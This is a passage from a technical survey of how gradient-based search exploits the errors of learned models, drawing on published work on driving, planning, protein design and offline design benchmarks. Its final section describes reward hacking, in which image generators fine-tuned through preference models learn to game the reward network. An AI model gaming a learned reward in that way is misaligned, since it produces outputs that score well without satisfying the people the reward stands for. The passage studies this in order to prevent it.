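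Networks can still make similar predictions that are all wrong. Suppose ten engineers each fit a straight line to their own 100 recordings of the reward a − a², taken at actions spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, with measurement noise of 0.01. At an action of 1.4, the lines' predictions differ by only about 0.01, but all of them are too high by about 1.43. The predictions are similar because every engineer wrongly assumes that the reward is linear. Neural networks are more flexible, but networks of the same design trained on the same data also tend to extrapolate in similar ways. A fault in the data affects all of them, which may be why penalising disagreement helped less on Wall than the round-trip check did.

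The search also has to distinguish the networks' uncertainty due to a lack of data from real randomness. Even with unlimited data, a model couldn't predict exactly when another driver will brake. A penalty on every kind of uncertainty would steer a car away from traffic even where the model describes the traffic well.

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, gave their world model a separate random input for events that the past doesn't determine. Their data were 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings of a California motorway, with 5,596 vehicle trajectories. The model predicted an overhead picture of the surrounding traffic and the car's own position and speed. They then trained a driving policy by passing gradients back through rollouts of the frozen model. The policy's cost was high when the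 car came close to other vehicles or overlapped the lane markings.

To measure the model's uncertainty, Henaff and colleagues used dropout, switching off a random tenth of the units at every layer to get a slightly different network each time. They held the random input fixed and summed the variances of the predictions across these networks. This variance grows with the length of a rollout even for recorded driving, so they compared it with its average at the same step. The penalty was zero if the variance was below that average and otherwise rose with the number of standard deviations above it. They set λ to 0.5.

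| | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Distance driven | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
| With penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |

Success means reaching the end of the road section without colliding or leaving the road. The policy with less than half the predicted cost never succeeded, while a policy that held its speed and direction succeeded 16.2 percent of the time. Since the two methods differed only in the penalty, this is strong evidence that the penalty prevented exploitation. One artificial feature of the test is that the other cars replayed their recorded paths and did not react to the controlled car.

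Henaff and colleagues also trained a policy to follow the recorded drivers' trajectories through a deterministic version of the model, without an uncertainty penalty. This policy succeeded 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for the penalised policy with the same model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the policy near states similar to those in the model's training data, regardless of the method used.

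The fixed dataset made the problem worse. A car that can act while it learns will try the actions its model overrates, detect the error and add the results to its data. When the only data are recordings of other drivers, the error remains no matter how often the policy exploits it.

The uncertainty penalty does not correct a badly chosen cost. In the cost used by Henaff and colleagues, the required distance to other cars grew with speed, so a policy could lower its cost by driving very slowly. They had to block the part of the gradient that rewarded slowing down.

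### A short search from a good policy

*Dream-MPC*, the planner by Spieler and Behnke described earlier, restricts the search in several ways at once. Besides starting from a trained policy's suggestions and planning only three steps ahead, it gives each of its five candidate plans a single gradient step of size 0.1. It also subtracts a penalty for disagreement among *M* critics:

$$u=\operatorname{mean}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M)\cdot\operatorname{std}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M)$$

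The q̂ values are the critics' predictions of total future reward. The planner subtracts 0.01*u* at each predicted step and again at the end of the plan. For example, if the predictions have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, *u* is 1,000 and the planner subtracts 10.

Spieler and Behnke multiply by the mean so that one weight will suit tasks with different reward scales. But the standard deviation already grows in proportion to the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies *u* by 100 and makes the penalty ten times as strong relative to the reward. If the predicted values were negative, *u* would be negative too, and the planner would favour actions on which the critics disagree. The formula also doesn't account for errors in the predicted states unless they make the critics disagree.

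Spieler and Behnke tested the planner on 24 tasks, eight from each of three sets: DeepMind Control (mostly simulated animals and simple machines), Meta-World (a robot arm) and HumanoidBench (a humanoid with two hands). They took agents trained with other researchers' methods, TD-MPC2 and BMPC, and replaced only the planner. TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions that its critics rate highly, while BMPC trains its policy to imitate a sampling planner. The table shows success rates for Meta-World and average returns for the other two sets.

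| Agent and tasks | Sampling planner | Policy alone | Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC, DeepMind Control | 711 | 706 | 725 |
| BMPC, Meta-World | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| BMPC, HumanoidBench | 769 | 428 | 874 |
| TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control | 657 | 367 | 433 |
| TD-MPC2, Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| TD-MPC2, HumanoidBench | 761 | 224 | 379 |

With BMPC, *Dream-MPC* had a mean normalised score 20.5 percent higher than the sampling planner's. It beat the sampling planner on all three sets, though on Meta-World the policy did slightly better without any planning. With TD-MPC2, whose policy is much weaker, it improved on the policy but did worse than the sampling planner on all three sets. So gradient planning's advantage over sampling depends on a good starting policy. Each average comes from only three training runs per task.

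To find out which parts mattered, Spieler and Behnke removed them one at a time on four tasks, using BMPC agents.

| Version | Acrobot | Humanoid Run | Button Press | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete planner | 596 | 531 | 0.67 | 4,348 |
| No penalty | 583 | 524 | 1.00 | 4,239 |
| No gradient step | 579 | 496 | 0.97 | 2,362 |
| Random starts | 554 | 7 | 0.70 | 842 |

Removing the penalty made little difference. The changes on Acrobot, Humanoid Run and Reach are smaller than the spread between runs. On Button Press, the complete planner did worse than the version without the penalty, but its figures are what one would get if one of the three runs had failed in every episode. The gradient step mattered most on Reach, where it nearly doubled the return. Starting from the policy was essential on Humanoid Run, where the version with random starts failed despite having 512 candidates and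 five gradient steps.

Spieler and Behnke attribute the penalty's small effect to the accuracy of BMPC's critics, and report that the penalty had a larger effect when *Dream-MPC* also chose the actions during training. Other results suggest that starting from a policy and searching only briefly provides most of the protection against model errors. The close match between predicted and actual returns on the two-link pendulum, mentioned earlier, came from a version of the planner without the penalty. In other tests, more gradient steps or a longer horizon sometimes lowered the return. Spieler and Behnke suggest that model errors may be the cause.

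The same penalty sometimes harmed planners that sample. On HumanoidBench, it lowered TD-MPC2's average return from 761 to 166 and BMPC's from 769 to 608. Nearly all of TD-MPC2's loss came from one task, Reach, where its return fell from 5,037 to 399. BMPC's average on the other seven tasks rose. Without the penalty, returns were in the thousands on Reach and below 500 on the other seven tasks, so multiplying by the mean may have made the penalty far too strong on Reach. *Dream-MPC* would be less exposed to this problem because a single gradient step usually can't move the action far from the one the policy proposes.

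Spieler and Behnke also tested whether disagreement among critics tracks their errors, using a simulated running dog and a BMPC agent with five critics. The rank correlation between disagreement and error size was 0.68 when the policy acted alone and 0.46 with *Dream-MPC*. Disagreement is therefore a useful but incomplete warning of error, and it was less informative about the actions the gradient planner chose.

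### A policy that climbs its own critic

In actor-critic learning, the critic's overestimates can accumulate. A method such as DDPG trains the critic to match the target r + γQ(s', μ(s')). The policy μ has learned to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values, including some that are too high. The overestimate for the next state enters the target, so the critic learns it as part of the value of the current state, and later updates pass it back to earlier states. If the policy's choice adds 0.1 to the overestimate at every step and γ is 0.99, the total can grow to about 10.

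A world model trained on recorded outcomes doesn't have this particular problem, whereas a critic does because its training targets are partly its own predictions.

Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger proposed a remedy in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). Their method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two predictions in the target for both. The lower prediction can be written as

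$$\min(Q_1,Q_2)=\frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2}-\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

The last term is the standard deviation of the two predictions, so this is the penalised objective with disagreement as the penalty and λ fixed at 1. TD3 applies this penalty to the critics' targets, but trains the policy to maximise only the first critic. It also adds a little noise to the action in the target, to reduce the effect of narrow peaks in the critic, and updates the policy less often than the critics.

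Taking the lower prediction can make the target too low. If the critics had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the target would be 0.56 too low on average. An underestimate, like a penalty that is too large, usually does less harm than an overestimate. The two critics learn from the same experience and targets, so they can make the same error.

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates became standard in later methods, including soft actor-critic. TD-MPC2 keeps five critics and computes its targets from the lower estimate of two chosen at random. Spieler and Behnke found that its value estimates on the running dog task were still too high early in training and too low at the end. They point to a mismatch also described in earlier work: the planner chooses the actions that the agent executes, but the critics have to estimate the value of the policy's actions, which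 may be quite different. BMPC, whose policy imitates the planner, had smaller value errors on the same task. Its policy is not trained to maximize a critic's estimate, so training does not directly push it toward overrated actions.

### Checks outside the search

These penalties are all part of the score that the search maximises, so the search can exploit their errors too. It cannot follow the gradient of a separate check applied only after the search. Such screening is worthwhile in protein design, for example, because laboratory tests are slow.

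In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (*Nature*, 2025), Martin Pacesa, Lennart Nickel and colleagues design proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. The learned model is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. BindCraft holds the model's weights fixed and changes the sequence along the gradient until AlphaFold2 confidently predicts that the new protein binds to the target. The search starts with a mixture of amino acids at each position, as in the relaxation described earlier, and gradually settles on a single amino acid at each.

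A sequence found in this way may owe its high score to an error in AlphaFold2. BindCraft therefore applies three further steps before anything goes to the laboratory:

- Another network, trained to propose sequences for a given structure, redesigns the parts of the protein away from the binding surface. This replaces much of the sequence that the gradient search produced with one more typical of real proteins.
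- A version of AlphaFold2 trained only on single proteins predicts the structure of the pair again. It has different weights from the version used in the search, but a similar design and much of the same training data, so the two may share errors.
- Rosetta, a program based largely on the physics of molecules, scores the predicted structure. Its errors have a different origin and are less likely to coincide with AlphaFold2's.

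In the laboratory, between 10 and 100 percent of the tested designs bound to their target, depending on the target. The tested designs had already passed the screens, so these rates measure the whole procedure and don't show how much each safeguard contributed. The laboratory test is the only step that measures the true reward, and it can catch errors that all the models share.

The value of a screen depends on how independent its errors are of the first model's. Suppose a search produces 1,000 designs, of which 10 work, and the screen passes all 10. If it also passes 1 percent of the other 990, about half of the designs sent to the laboratory will work. If the screen shares many of the first model's errors and passes 30 percent of the failures, only about 3 percent will work.

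A screen also becomes less reliable as engineers use it to select from more designs. If they keep only the designs with the highest screening scores, they begin to select for the screen's errors, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Screening only removes designs, so when the model's gradient rarely leads to one that works, a better screen saves laboratory time but doesn't produce more good designs.

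## Training the model for the search that will use it

Penalties and screens leave the model's errors in place and try to keep bad actions from getting through. Engineers can also train the model differently, so that it makes fewer of the errors a search would exploit. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error on the recorded data *D*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,r)\sim D}\big[(f_w(a)-r)^2\big]$$

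In this average, an error on an action counts in proportion to how many recordings are near that action, and an error on an action unlike any recording doesn't count at all. The search then uses the model on actions unlike the recorded ones. In the straight-line example, the training loss depended only on actions between 0 and 0.4, but the search ended at 1.4. Nathan Lambert and colleagues called this problem objective mismatch in 2020.

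The natural remedy is to train the model on the actions that the search visits. Those actions depend on the model, so training has to keep generating new examples as the weights change. Each example also needs a target, even if nobody has recorded that action. An agent that can act can try the action and use the real outcome. Conservative training has no outcome to use, so it lowers the model's prediction for the action. Adversarial training changes recorded actions only slightly and uses their recorded outcomes as targets.

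### Correction by acting

An agent that can act in its environment executes the action its search found, records the result and retrains the model on the old and new data together. The search favours actions whose rewards the model overestimates, so the new recordings come from where the overestimates are largest. In the straight-line example, the robot would execute the action of 1.4 and record a reward of −0.56 instead of the predicted 0.87. The squared error there is about 2, while none in the original range exceeds 0.0008, so the new recording has a large effect on the retraining loss.

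Suppose the agent repeats this until the search returns an action *i* whose outcome the model predicts correctly. The optimism at *i* is then zero. If *i* also has the highest predicted reward, the earlier bound on the loss from trusting the model becomes

$$r_j-r_i\;\le\;-e_j$$

where *j* is the best action and e_j the optimism there. No overrated action can cause a loss any more. What remains is the risk that the model underrates the best action, and the agent has no reason to try an action that its model underrates.

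The example shows both the benefit and this risk. If the robot adds its disappointing result to the 40 original recordings, a refitted straight line slopes downwards, at about −0.26, so the search goes the wrong way from 0.2. Adding more recordings wouldn't fix this, because a straight line can't describe a reward that rises and then falls. A more flexible model might join neighbouring recordings with straight segments. Its prediction falls from 0.24 at an action of 0.4 to −0.56 at 1.4. After a single bad trial, its highest prediction is therefore at 0.4, which earns almost the best possible reward. But the model predicts only 0.16 for the best action, 0.5, which would earn 0.25. The robot will find that action only if it sometimes tries actions other than the one with the highest prediction, for example by adding noise, as Boney and colleagues did with their penalised planners.

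Correcting the model takes many trials when actions have many components, because a model that no longer overrates one plan may still overrate thousands of others. Each trial also takes far longer than a prediction. Agrawal and colleagues found that 25 steps took between 0.7 and 4.5 seconds in three simulators, compared with 0.03 seconds in their world model. A physical robot can't run faster than real time, and someone has to reset it after each attempt. In design problems, as Trabucco and colleagues point out, a trial may mean synthesising a protein or building a robot.

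The trials are informative, and can be dangerous, because the search picks out actions whose real outcome is much worse than the model predicts. For the chemical reactor described earlier, engineers would have had to exceed the pressure limit to learn that the plan exceeds it. When engineers have only a fixed dataset, such as the motorway recordings or the results of past experiments, they can't run trials to correct the model.

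### Conservative objective models

For fixed datasets, Trabucco and colleagues proposed conservative objective models (COMs). They build on conservative Q-learning, a method for training critics on recorded data that Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. A COM learns to predict the score *y* of a design *x*, such as the shape of a robot's body. During training, gradient ascent on the unfinished model produces designs that it may overrate, and the next update lowers their predicted scores. The objective is

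$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(f_w(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f_w(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f_w(x)]\Big)$$

where μ is the set of designs found by gradient ascent. The first term is ordinary training. The second lowers the predictions for the designs in μ and raises those for the recorded designs, with a strength set by α. Without the raising part, the model could reduce the objective by lowering every prediction, including those for designs whose scores are on record. The training loop has four steps.

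1. Take a batch of recorded designs and their scores.
2. From each design, take 50 gradient steps up the current model's predicted score. The end points form μ.
3. Update the weights to reduce the objective, treating the end points as fixed.
4. Repeat with the next batch and the updated model.

After training, the search starts from the best recorded design and takes 50 steps, the same number used in training. Trabucco and colleagues match the two because training has lowered the model's predictions only for designs that 50 steps can reach. A longer search could move into a region where training has not lowered them.

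The straight-line example shows the effect of α. Suppose the ascent in training takes four steps of size 0.5, as the earlier search did. The table gives the slope the line settles at and the result of a final search from 0.2.

| α | Slope of the line | Action reached | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.87 | −0.56 |
| 0.002 | 0.46 | 1.12 | 0.57 | −0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
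| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

With α at 0.02, the search happens to stop at the best action, and the model's predicted score there is slightly too low. The model also fits the recordings less well, because a line can only give a lower prediction at 1.4 by becoming flatter everywhere. A neural network can fit a curve, so it can stay closer to the recorded scores, but the same trade-off remains near the edge of the data.

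Engineers cannot test values of α with only a fixed dataset, so Trabucco and colleagues adjust α during training. They rescale the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and set a limit τ on how far the average prediction in μ may exceed the average for the recorded designs. Training increases α while the difference is above τ and decreases it while the difference is below. A limit of τ = 0.5 allows the model to predict an average improvement of half a standard deviation after 50 steps of gradient ascent. They used 0.5 for all tasks with continuous designs and 2.0 for all tasks with discrete ones.

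Trabucco and colleagues also prove that if α is large enough, the model's average prediction for designs found by gradient ascent is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes a simplified theory of neural-network training and limits on how steep the true and learned functions are. Because the result covers only the average, predictions for individual designs can still be too high, and keeping only the designs with the highest predictions tends to select those.

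### Results on Design-Bench

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a public benchmark that they also developed. Each method proposes 128 designs and is evaluated on their best and median true scores. The normalised score of the best design, averaged over the tasks, was 0.985 for COMs, 0.750 for plain gradient ascent on an ordinary model, and 0.852 for gradient ascent on the mean of several models.

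Taking the best of 128 designs hides most of the failures. It also assumes that someone can test all 128, although the method is meant for cases where tests are expensive. The median shows what a typical design achieves.

| Task | Size of a design | Best recorded score | Plain gradient ascent, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (body of a four-legged robot) | 60 numbers | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
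| D'Kitty (another four-legged robot) | 56 numbers | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper Controller (weights of a policy) | 5,126 numbers | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 86 numbers | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| TF Bind 8 (DNA) | 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| UTR (DNA) | 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

COMs did far better than plain gradient ascent on the three robot tasks, where plain ascent's typical design was much worse than the best one already on record. Even so, the typical COMs design only matched the best recorded one on D'Kitty and fell short of it on the other two. On the superconductor and TF Bind 8 tasks, plain gradient ascent typically found designs that scored well above the best recorded one, and conservative training gave up much of that gain. Conservative training therefore helps when the model extrapolates badly but leads to somewhat worse designs when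 it extrapolates well, and engineers can't tell from the predictions which case they are in.

COMs were also less sensitive to the length of the search. Trabucco and colleagues measured the true score after every gradient step and found that plain gradient ascent did well up to a point and then deteriorated, while the scores of designs from COMs stayed steady as the steps continued. An engineer with only a fixed dataset can't see the true scores, and so can't use them to decide when to stop.

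Trabucco and colleagues claim their largest advantage on Hopper Controller, where they report a score 1.3 times that of the best earlier method. *ROMO* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2023) found that the recorded scores for this task are wrong. Design-Bench's scoring function expects rescaled designs, but the dataset's creators applied it to designs that hadn't been rescaled. As a result, the function gives mediocre scores to many designs that the dataset lists as excellent. Another research group had noticed the discrepancy in two earlier papers. The fault makes the factor of 1.3 unreliable, but it doesn't show that COMs would have lost a fair comparison, because it affects every method that learns from the dataset. The results on the two robot bodies are unaffected.

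Chen and colleagues recomputed the scores and found that nearly all the designs were poor. Some researchers have left the task out for this reason, but Chen and colleagues kept it because problems with few recordings and thousands of numbers per design also occur in practice.

### Excess caution

A COM's search starts from the best recorded design, so an overly cautious model usually does little harm. If the model underrates everything nearby, the search stays close to a design that is already good. Chen and colleagues studied a harder situation in which some of the inputs are fixed. A power station operator, for example, can't choose the temperature of the incoming air. The best recorded designs may not be possible under today's conditions, so the search has to start from a mediocre design and pass through unfamiliar ones to reach a good one. If the model predicts low scores for everything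 unfamiliar, the search can get stuck near its starting point.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on the Hartmann function, a standard test problem with several peaks. It has three inputs, one of which they fixed, and a maximum of 3.86. The training data were 10,000 random points, excluding those with the highest and lowest scores, and the searches started from poor points with an average score of 0.12. Searches on COMs often stopped at places that were not peaks of the true function. The researchers suspect that training had lowered some predictions too far and created false peaks in the model.

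Their own method, ROMO, bases its caution on the scores of similar recorded designs. For each design, it retrieves the most similar ones and computes a weighted average of their scores. One network uses this average to make a reference prediction. A second network sees only the design itself, and training encourages its prediction to stay close to the reference but not above it. The model averages the two predictions. The second network is necessary because the first relies so heavily on the retrieved scores that its gradient gives little information about how to change the design. In the Hartmann test, searches that used only the first network often moved in the wrong direction.

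On the Hartmann function, the average final score was 1.00 for plain gradient ascent, 1.13 for COMs and 1.82 for the better version of ROMO. COMs had a small advantage over an ordinary model despite the false peaks. In a task with real data, balancing the load between mobile-phone base stations, the searches could change only 36 of 138 numbers. All three methods raised the average score from 82.0 to between 92 and 95, and COMs scored lowest. Much of the difference between methods disappears when there are many recordings (100,000 in this case).

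Two later methods for fixed datasets, MATCH-OPT (2024) and OptBias (2026), both described earlier, also try to improve the model's gradient instead of lowering its predictions. Neither makes caution unnecessary in general. MATCH-OPT, for example, fell behind plain gradient ascent when the dataset was small.

### The gap between model and simulator

Another way to change the model is to smooth it. Trabucco and colleagues doubted that smoothing would prevent overestimates if the true score is itself uneven. Agrawal and colleagues found it effective for planning with world models, where an uneven objective can stop the search before it reaches a good plan.

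They began with DINO-WM and asked whether it predicts planned actions less accurately than recorded ones. Let *m* be the world model, Φ the encoder that turns an image into a latent state, and *h* the simulator. The error at step *t* is

$$\Delta_t=\big\|m(\Phi(s_t),a_t)-\Phi(h(s_t,a_t))\big\|^2$$

Agrawal and colleagues measured the model's error in predicting each next state, giving it the true current state at every step so that errors didn't build up along the trajectory. They averaged this error over recorded trajectories, then over the actions produced by 300 steps of gradient-based planning between the same start and goal. On Push-T, DINO-WM's error was larger for the planned actions. This is direct evidence of the mismatch between training and planning, because the difference comes from unfamiliar actions and not from errors accumulating over long rollouts.

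They then continued the model's training in two different ways. Online world modelling is a form of correction by acting:

1. Take a recorded trajectory and plan from its first state to its last with the current model.
2. Execute the whole plan in the simulator and record the states that actually follow.
3. Add this trajectory to a new dataset, train the model on it, and repeat.

Agrawal and colleagues compare this to DAgger, a 2011 method for training a policy by imitation. In DAgger, the policy acts, and an expert supplies the correct action for each state the policy reaches. Here, the planner acts, and the simulator supplies the correct next state.

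Adversarial world modelling uses only the recordings. It looks for a small change to each latent state and action that makes the model's prediction as bad as possible, then trains the model to make the right prediction anyway:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|m_w(z_t+\delta_z,\,a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big]$$

No entry of the changes δ may exceed a set radius, a fraction of the usual spread of latent states or actions. Training starts from a random change within the radius and calculates the gradient of the error with respect to it. It then moves every entry in the direction that increases the error and clips the result to the radius. This is close to Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on image classifiers and needs only one extra backward pass. Attacks with two or three steps took longer without giving consistently better planners. On PointMaze, for example,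 a pass through the data took 120 minutes with one step and 201 with three, and planning succeeded 94 percent of the time with either.

The target z_{t+1} is slightly wrong for the changed inputs, because a different action leads to a different state. But training on these inputs penalizes sharp variation in the model's predictions more heavily. In the earlier example, the model's prediction equals the true reward plus a ripple of 0.01 sin(1000a), and the true slope is 0.8. In ordinary training, the ripple adds 0.00005 to the average squared error. If training can shift each action by up to 0.1, the ripple adds about 0.0014, nearly 30 times as much, so training pushes the network much harder to remove it. A very large radius would do harm, because the model would have to predict the same outcome for actions that lead to different ones. In tests on Wall, planning could get much worse when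 the radius for latent states reached half their usual spread.

Both methods reversed the gap on Push-T and Wall, making the error smaller for planned actions than for recorded ones. Adversarial training also did this on PointMaze, but the errors there were too small to judge the effect of planner data. The gap can also shrink because predictions for recorded actions get worse, so the success of executed plans is a better test of the model.

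### Success after fine-tuning

The table gives success rates in percent from the latest version of the paper. The gradient planner uses Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, and replans up to ten times. There are no results for planner data on Reacher.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, planner data | Gradient, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
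| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Adversarial training improved the gradient planner on every task. Each figure comes from 50 trajectories, so one trajectory is two percentage points. The gains on PointMaze and Reacher are too large to be chance, and those on Push-T and Wall probably are too. The planner's leads over CEM are less certain. It leads by only three trajectories on PointMaze and five on Reacher, although its lead of seven on Wall is more convincing. Agrawal and colleagues report standard deviations of about 3 to 12 points between batches of 16 trajectories, but these don't show how much retraining the models would change the results.

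In two other tasks, scored from 0 to 100, a simulated arm arranged a rope or a pile of small particles. Adversarial training raised the gradient planner's score from 17.7 to 39.5 on the rope, level with CEM, and from 74.1 to 78.7 on the particles, just below CEM's 80.3. It also raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 72 to 82 percent on Push-T and from 74 to 80 percent on Wall.

The comparison with CEM is uneven because only the gradient planner used the improved model. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, also gives results for CEM with the adversarially trained model. With replanning, CEM and the gradient planner both succeeded in 92 percent of trials on Push-T and 94 percent on Wall, while on PointMaze CEM reached 98 percent and the gradient planner 94. So with the same model, the gradient planner succeeded no more often than CEM, but it took about a tenth of the time.

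Replanning and Adam also contributed a great deal. Without replanning, the gradient planner using the adversarially trained model succeeded 82 percent of the time on Push-T, 70 percent on PointMaze and 34 percent on Wall. With replanning but ordinary gradient descent instead of Adam, the rates were 66, 50 and 14 percent. Evidently, a smoother model alone does not make a simple gradient search reliable.

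Agrawal and colleagues examined the landscape of predicted cost around a recorded solution for Push-T. They varied the solution along two directions, one towards the plan found with the original model and one towards the plan found with the adversarially trained model. After adversarial training, the landscape was smoother and the basin around the solution was wider. This supports their explanation, but a plan can change in many directions besides these two.

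In another test, on Wall, they varied the two radii from zero upwards and found that performance neither improved nor declined consistently in the lower part of the range. With both radii at zero, the method is just further training on the original recordings. Taken literally, this result means some or all of the improvement on Wall could come from longer training rather than the adversarial changes.

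### Why planner data helped so little

The latest version of the paper concludes that training on the planner's own trajectories is largely ineffective, while a smoother landscape makes gradient planning work. The first version presented both methods as substantial improvements, although adversarial training already did better with Adam on all three tasks. The conclusion about planner data changed even though both versions report the same results for it, 76, 88 and 80 percent. The rise from 68 to 88 percent on PointMaze is also too large to dismiss.

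On Push-T, the planner data removed the extra error on planned actions, but the success rate didn't change. If the search had been failing mainly because it exploited those errors, the success rate should have risen. More likely, the search was getting stuck. Training on new recordings teaches the model the outcomes of more actions but doesn't directly train its gradients, so its predictions can be accurate while its gradients remain too rough for the search to follow.

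CEM doesn't use the slopes, so its results are a partial check. In the first version, planner data raised its success on Push-T without replanning from 78 to 90 percent. This is consistent with the model's predictions improving without its gradients improving, though the difference could be due to chance. On PointMaze, however, CEM's success without replanning fell from 90 to 62 percent, possibly because the algorithm, as printed, continues training only on the new trajectories, so the model may have become worse at predicting other actions. The usual advice for correction by acting is to keep training on the old data too.

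The setting also favoured adversarial training in other ways. On PointMaze, adversarial training used all 2,000 recordings, while online world modelling used 500 planned trajectories. On Push-T, the numbers were 20,000 and 6,000. Every goal on these three tasks was a state only 25 steps away, and on Push-T it came from a recorded trajectory, so good plans were never far from the data. Because of this, and because frequent replanning already corrected many of the model's errors, there was less for new data to fix.

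The ranking also depends on the optimiser. When the planner used ordinary gradient descent with replanning instead of Adam, planner data was at least as useful as adversarial training on two of the three tasks. Planner data raised success on Wall from 12 to 38 percent, while adversarial training raised it to 14. On PointMaze, planner data raised success from 42 to 54 percent, and adversarial training raised it to 50.

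The result doesn't contradict the case for correction by acting, because the two methods fix different faults. Adversarial training makes a model easier to search near its recordings, but it adds no data on the outcomes of new actions. If it could shift the recorded actions in the straight-line example by 0.02, the line's slope would hardly change, and the search would still end near 1.4. The search would avoid the loss there only if the model were trained on a recording from that region or a penalty kept the search out of it.

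## When the learned reward stands for human judgement

In the robot experiments, researchers could measure a plan's optimism by executing it in a simulator. If a network predicts whether people will like a picture or approve of an answer, the true reward is a human judgement, which no simulator can supply. Tian and colleagues' test of 1,500 executed plans would require 1,500 human judgements. People also disagree, so researchers need about 400 comparisons to estimate how often raters prefer one image generator to another with a margin of error of five percentage points.

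Engineers usually train such a network, called a preference model, on pairs of outputs. A person picks the better of two outputs, *x* and *y*, and training adjusts the scores r̂ until

$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x)-\hat r(y))}}$$

matches the recorded choices as well as possible. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 to 88 percent. Only differences between scores have a meaning, so optimism appears as a gap between predicted and actual choices. If a new image leads an old one by 2 but raters choose it only half the time, the model overrates it.

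A high score can mislead in two ways. The model may overrate an image that people dislike, which is model exploitation. Or people may approve of the output, but their approval does not account for something important, such as whether an answer is true. More accurate predictions of approval would fix the first problem but not the second. Papers on image generation call both reward hacking.

### Fine-tuning an image generator through a preference model

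The clearest case of a gradient through a preference model comes from image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of, say, 50 steps until an image remains. In 2023, three groups fine-tuned such models by differentiating a reward network. Jiazheng Xu and colleagues introduced ImageReward, a preference model trained on about 137,000 expert comparisons, and a fine-tuning method called ReFL. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) proposed DRaFT, and Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues proposed AlignProp.

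All three train a policy. The diffusion model, with weights θ, is the policy, and the finished image x₀ is the action. For a text prompt *c*, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\hat r(x_0,c)=\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor is the action gradient, and the second carries it back through the denoising steps to the weights. These steps produce the image, whereas a world model only predicts what would happen. They therefore add no prediction errors, and the search can exploit only the reward network.

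The calculation is simplest for the last step. The denoiser ε_θ estimates the noise left in the nearly finished image x₁, and the sampler subtracts it, so x₀ = (x₁ − σ₁ε_θ(x₁, c))/α₁, where σ₁ and α₁ are fixed proportions of noise and image. Differentiating through this step alone gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\hat r=-\frac{\sigma_1}{\alpha_1}\,\frac{\partial\hat r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial\varepsilon_\theta}{\partial\theta}$$

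Gradient ascent therefore trains the denoiser to treat features that lower the score as noise to remove.

Clark and colleagues tried differentiating through the last *K* of 50 steps. The gradients grew with *K*, as they do in long rollouts, and the results for an aesthetic score got worse beyond *K* = 10. Using only the last step gave the best reward for the computing time. Training on that step also changed the earlier ones, because all the steps share the same weights. ReFL instead stops at a random point in the last 20 steps and scores a one-step guess at the finished image. AlignProp randomly varies the number of steps it differentiates through.

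DRaFT used the reward network's gradient to raise the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning method that used only the scores. But it also starts exploiting the network's errors sooner.

### What over-optimised images look like

Some of the improvement was real. After fine-tuning on a mixture of three reward networks, the generator nearly always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. But it also produced elaborate detail when the prompt called for a simple style. When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score alone, with 45 animal names as prompts, the images improved at first but eventually became nearly identical.

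This loss of variety would occur even if the reward network perfectly predicted how people rate single images. Training maximises the average score, and the highest average comes from producing the best-scoring image every time.

Other changes do expose a network's weaknesses. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a generator so that an image classifier would label its bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures, because the classifier relied heavily on texture. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes reward hacking in a large image generator as drastic shifts in contrast, vibrancy and colour.

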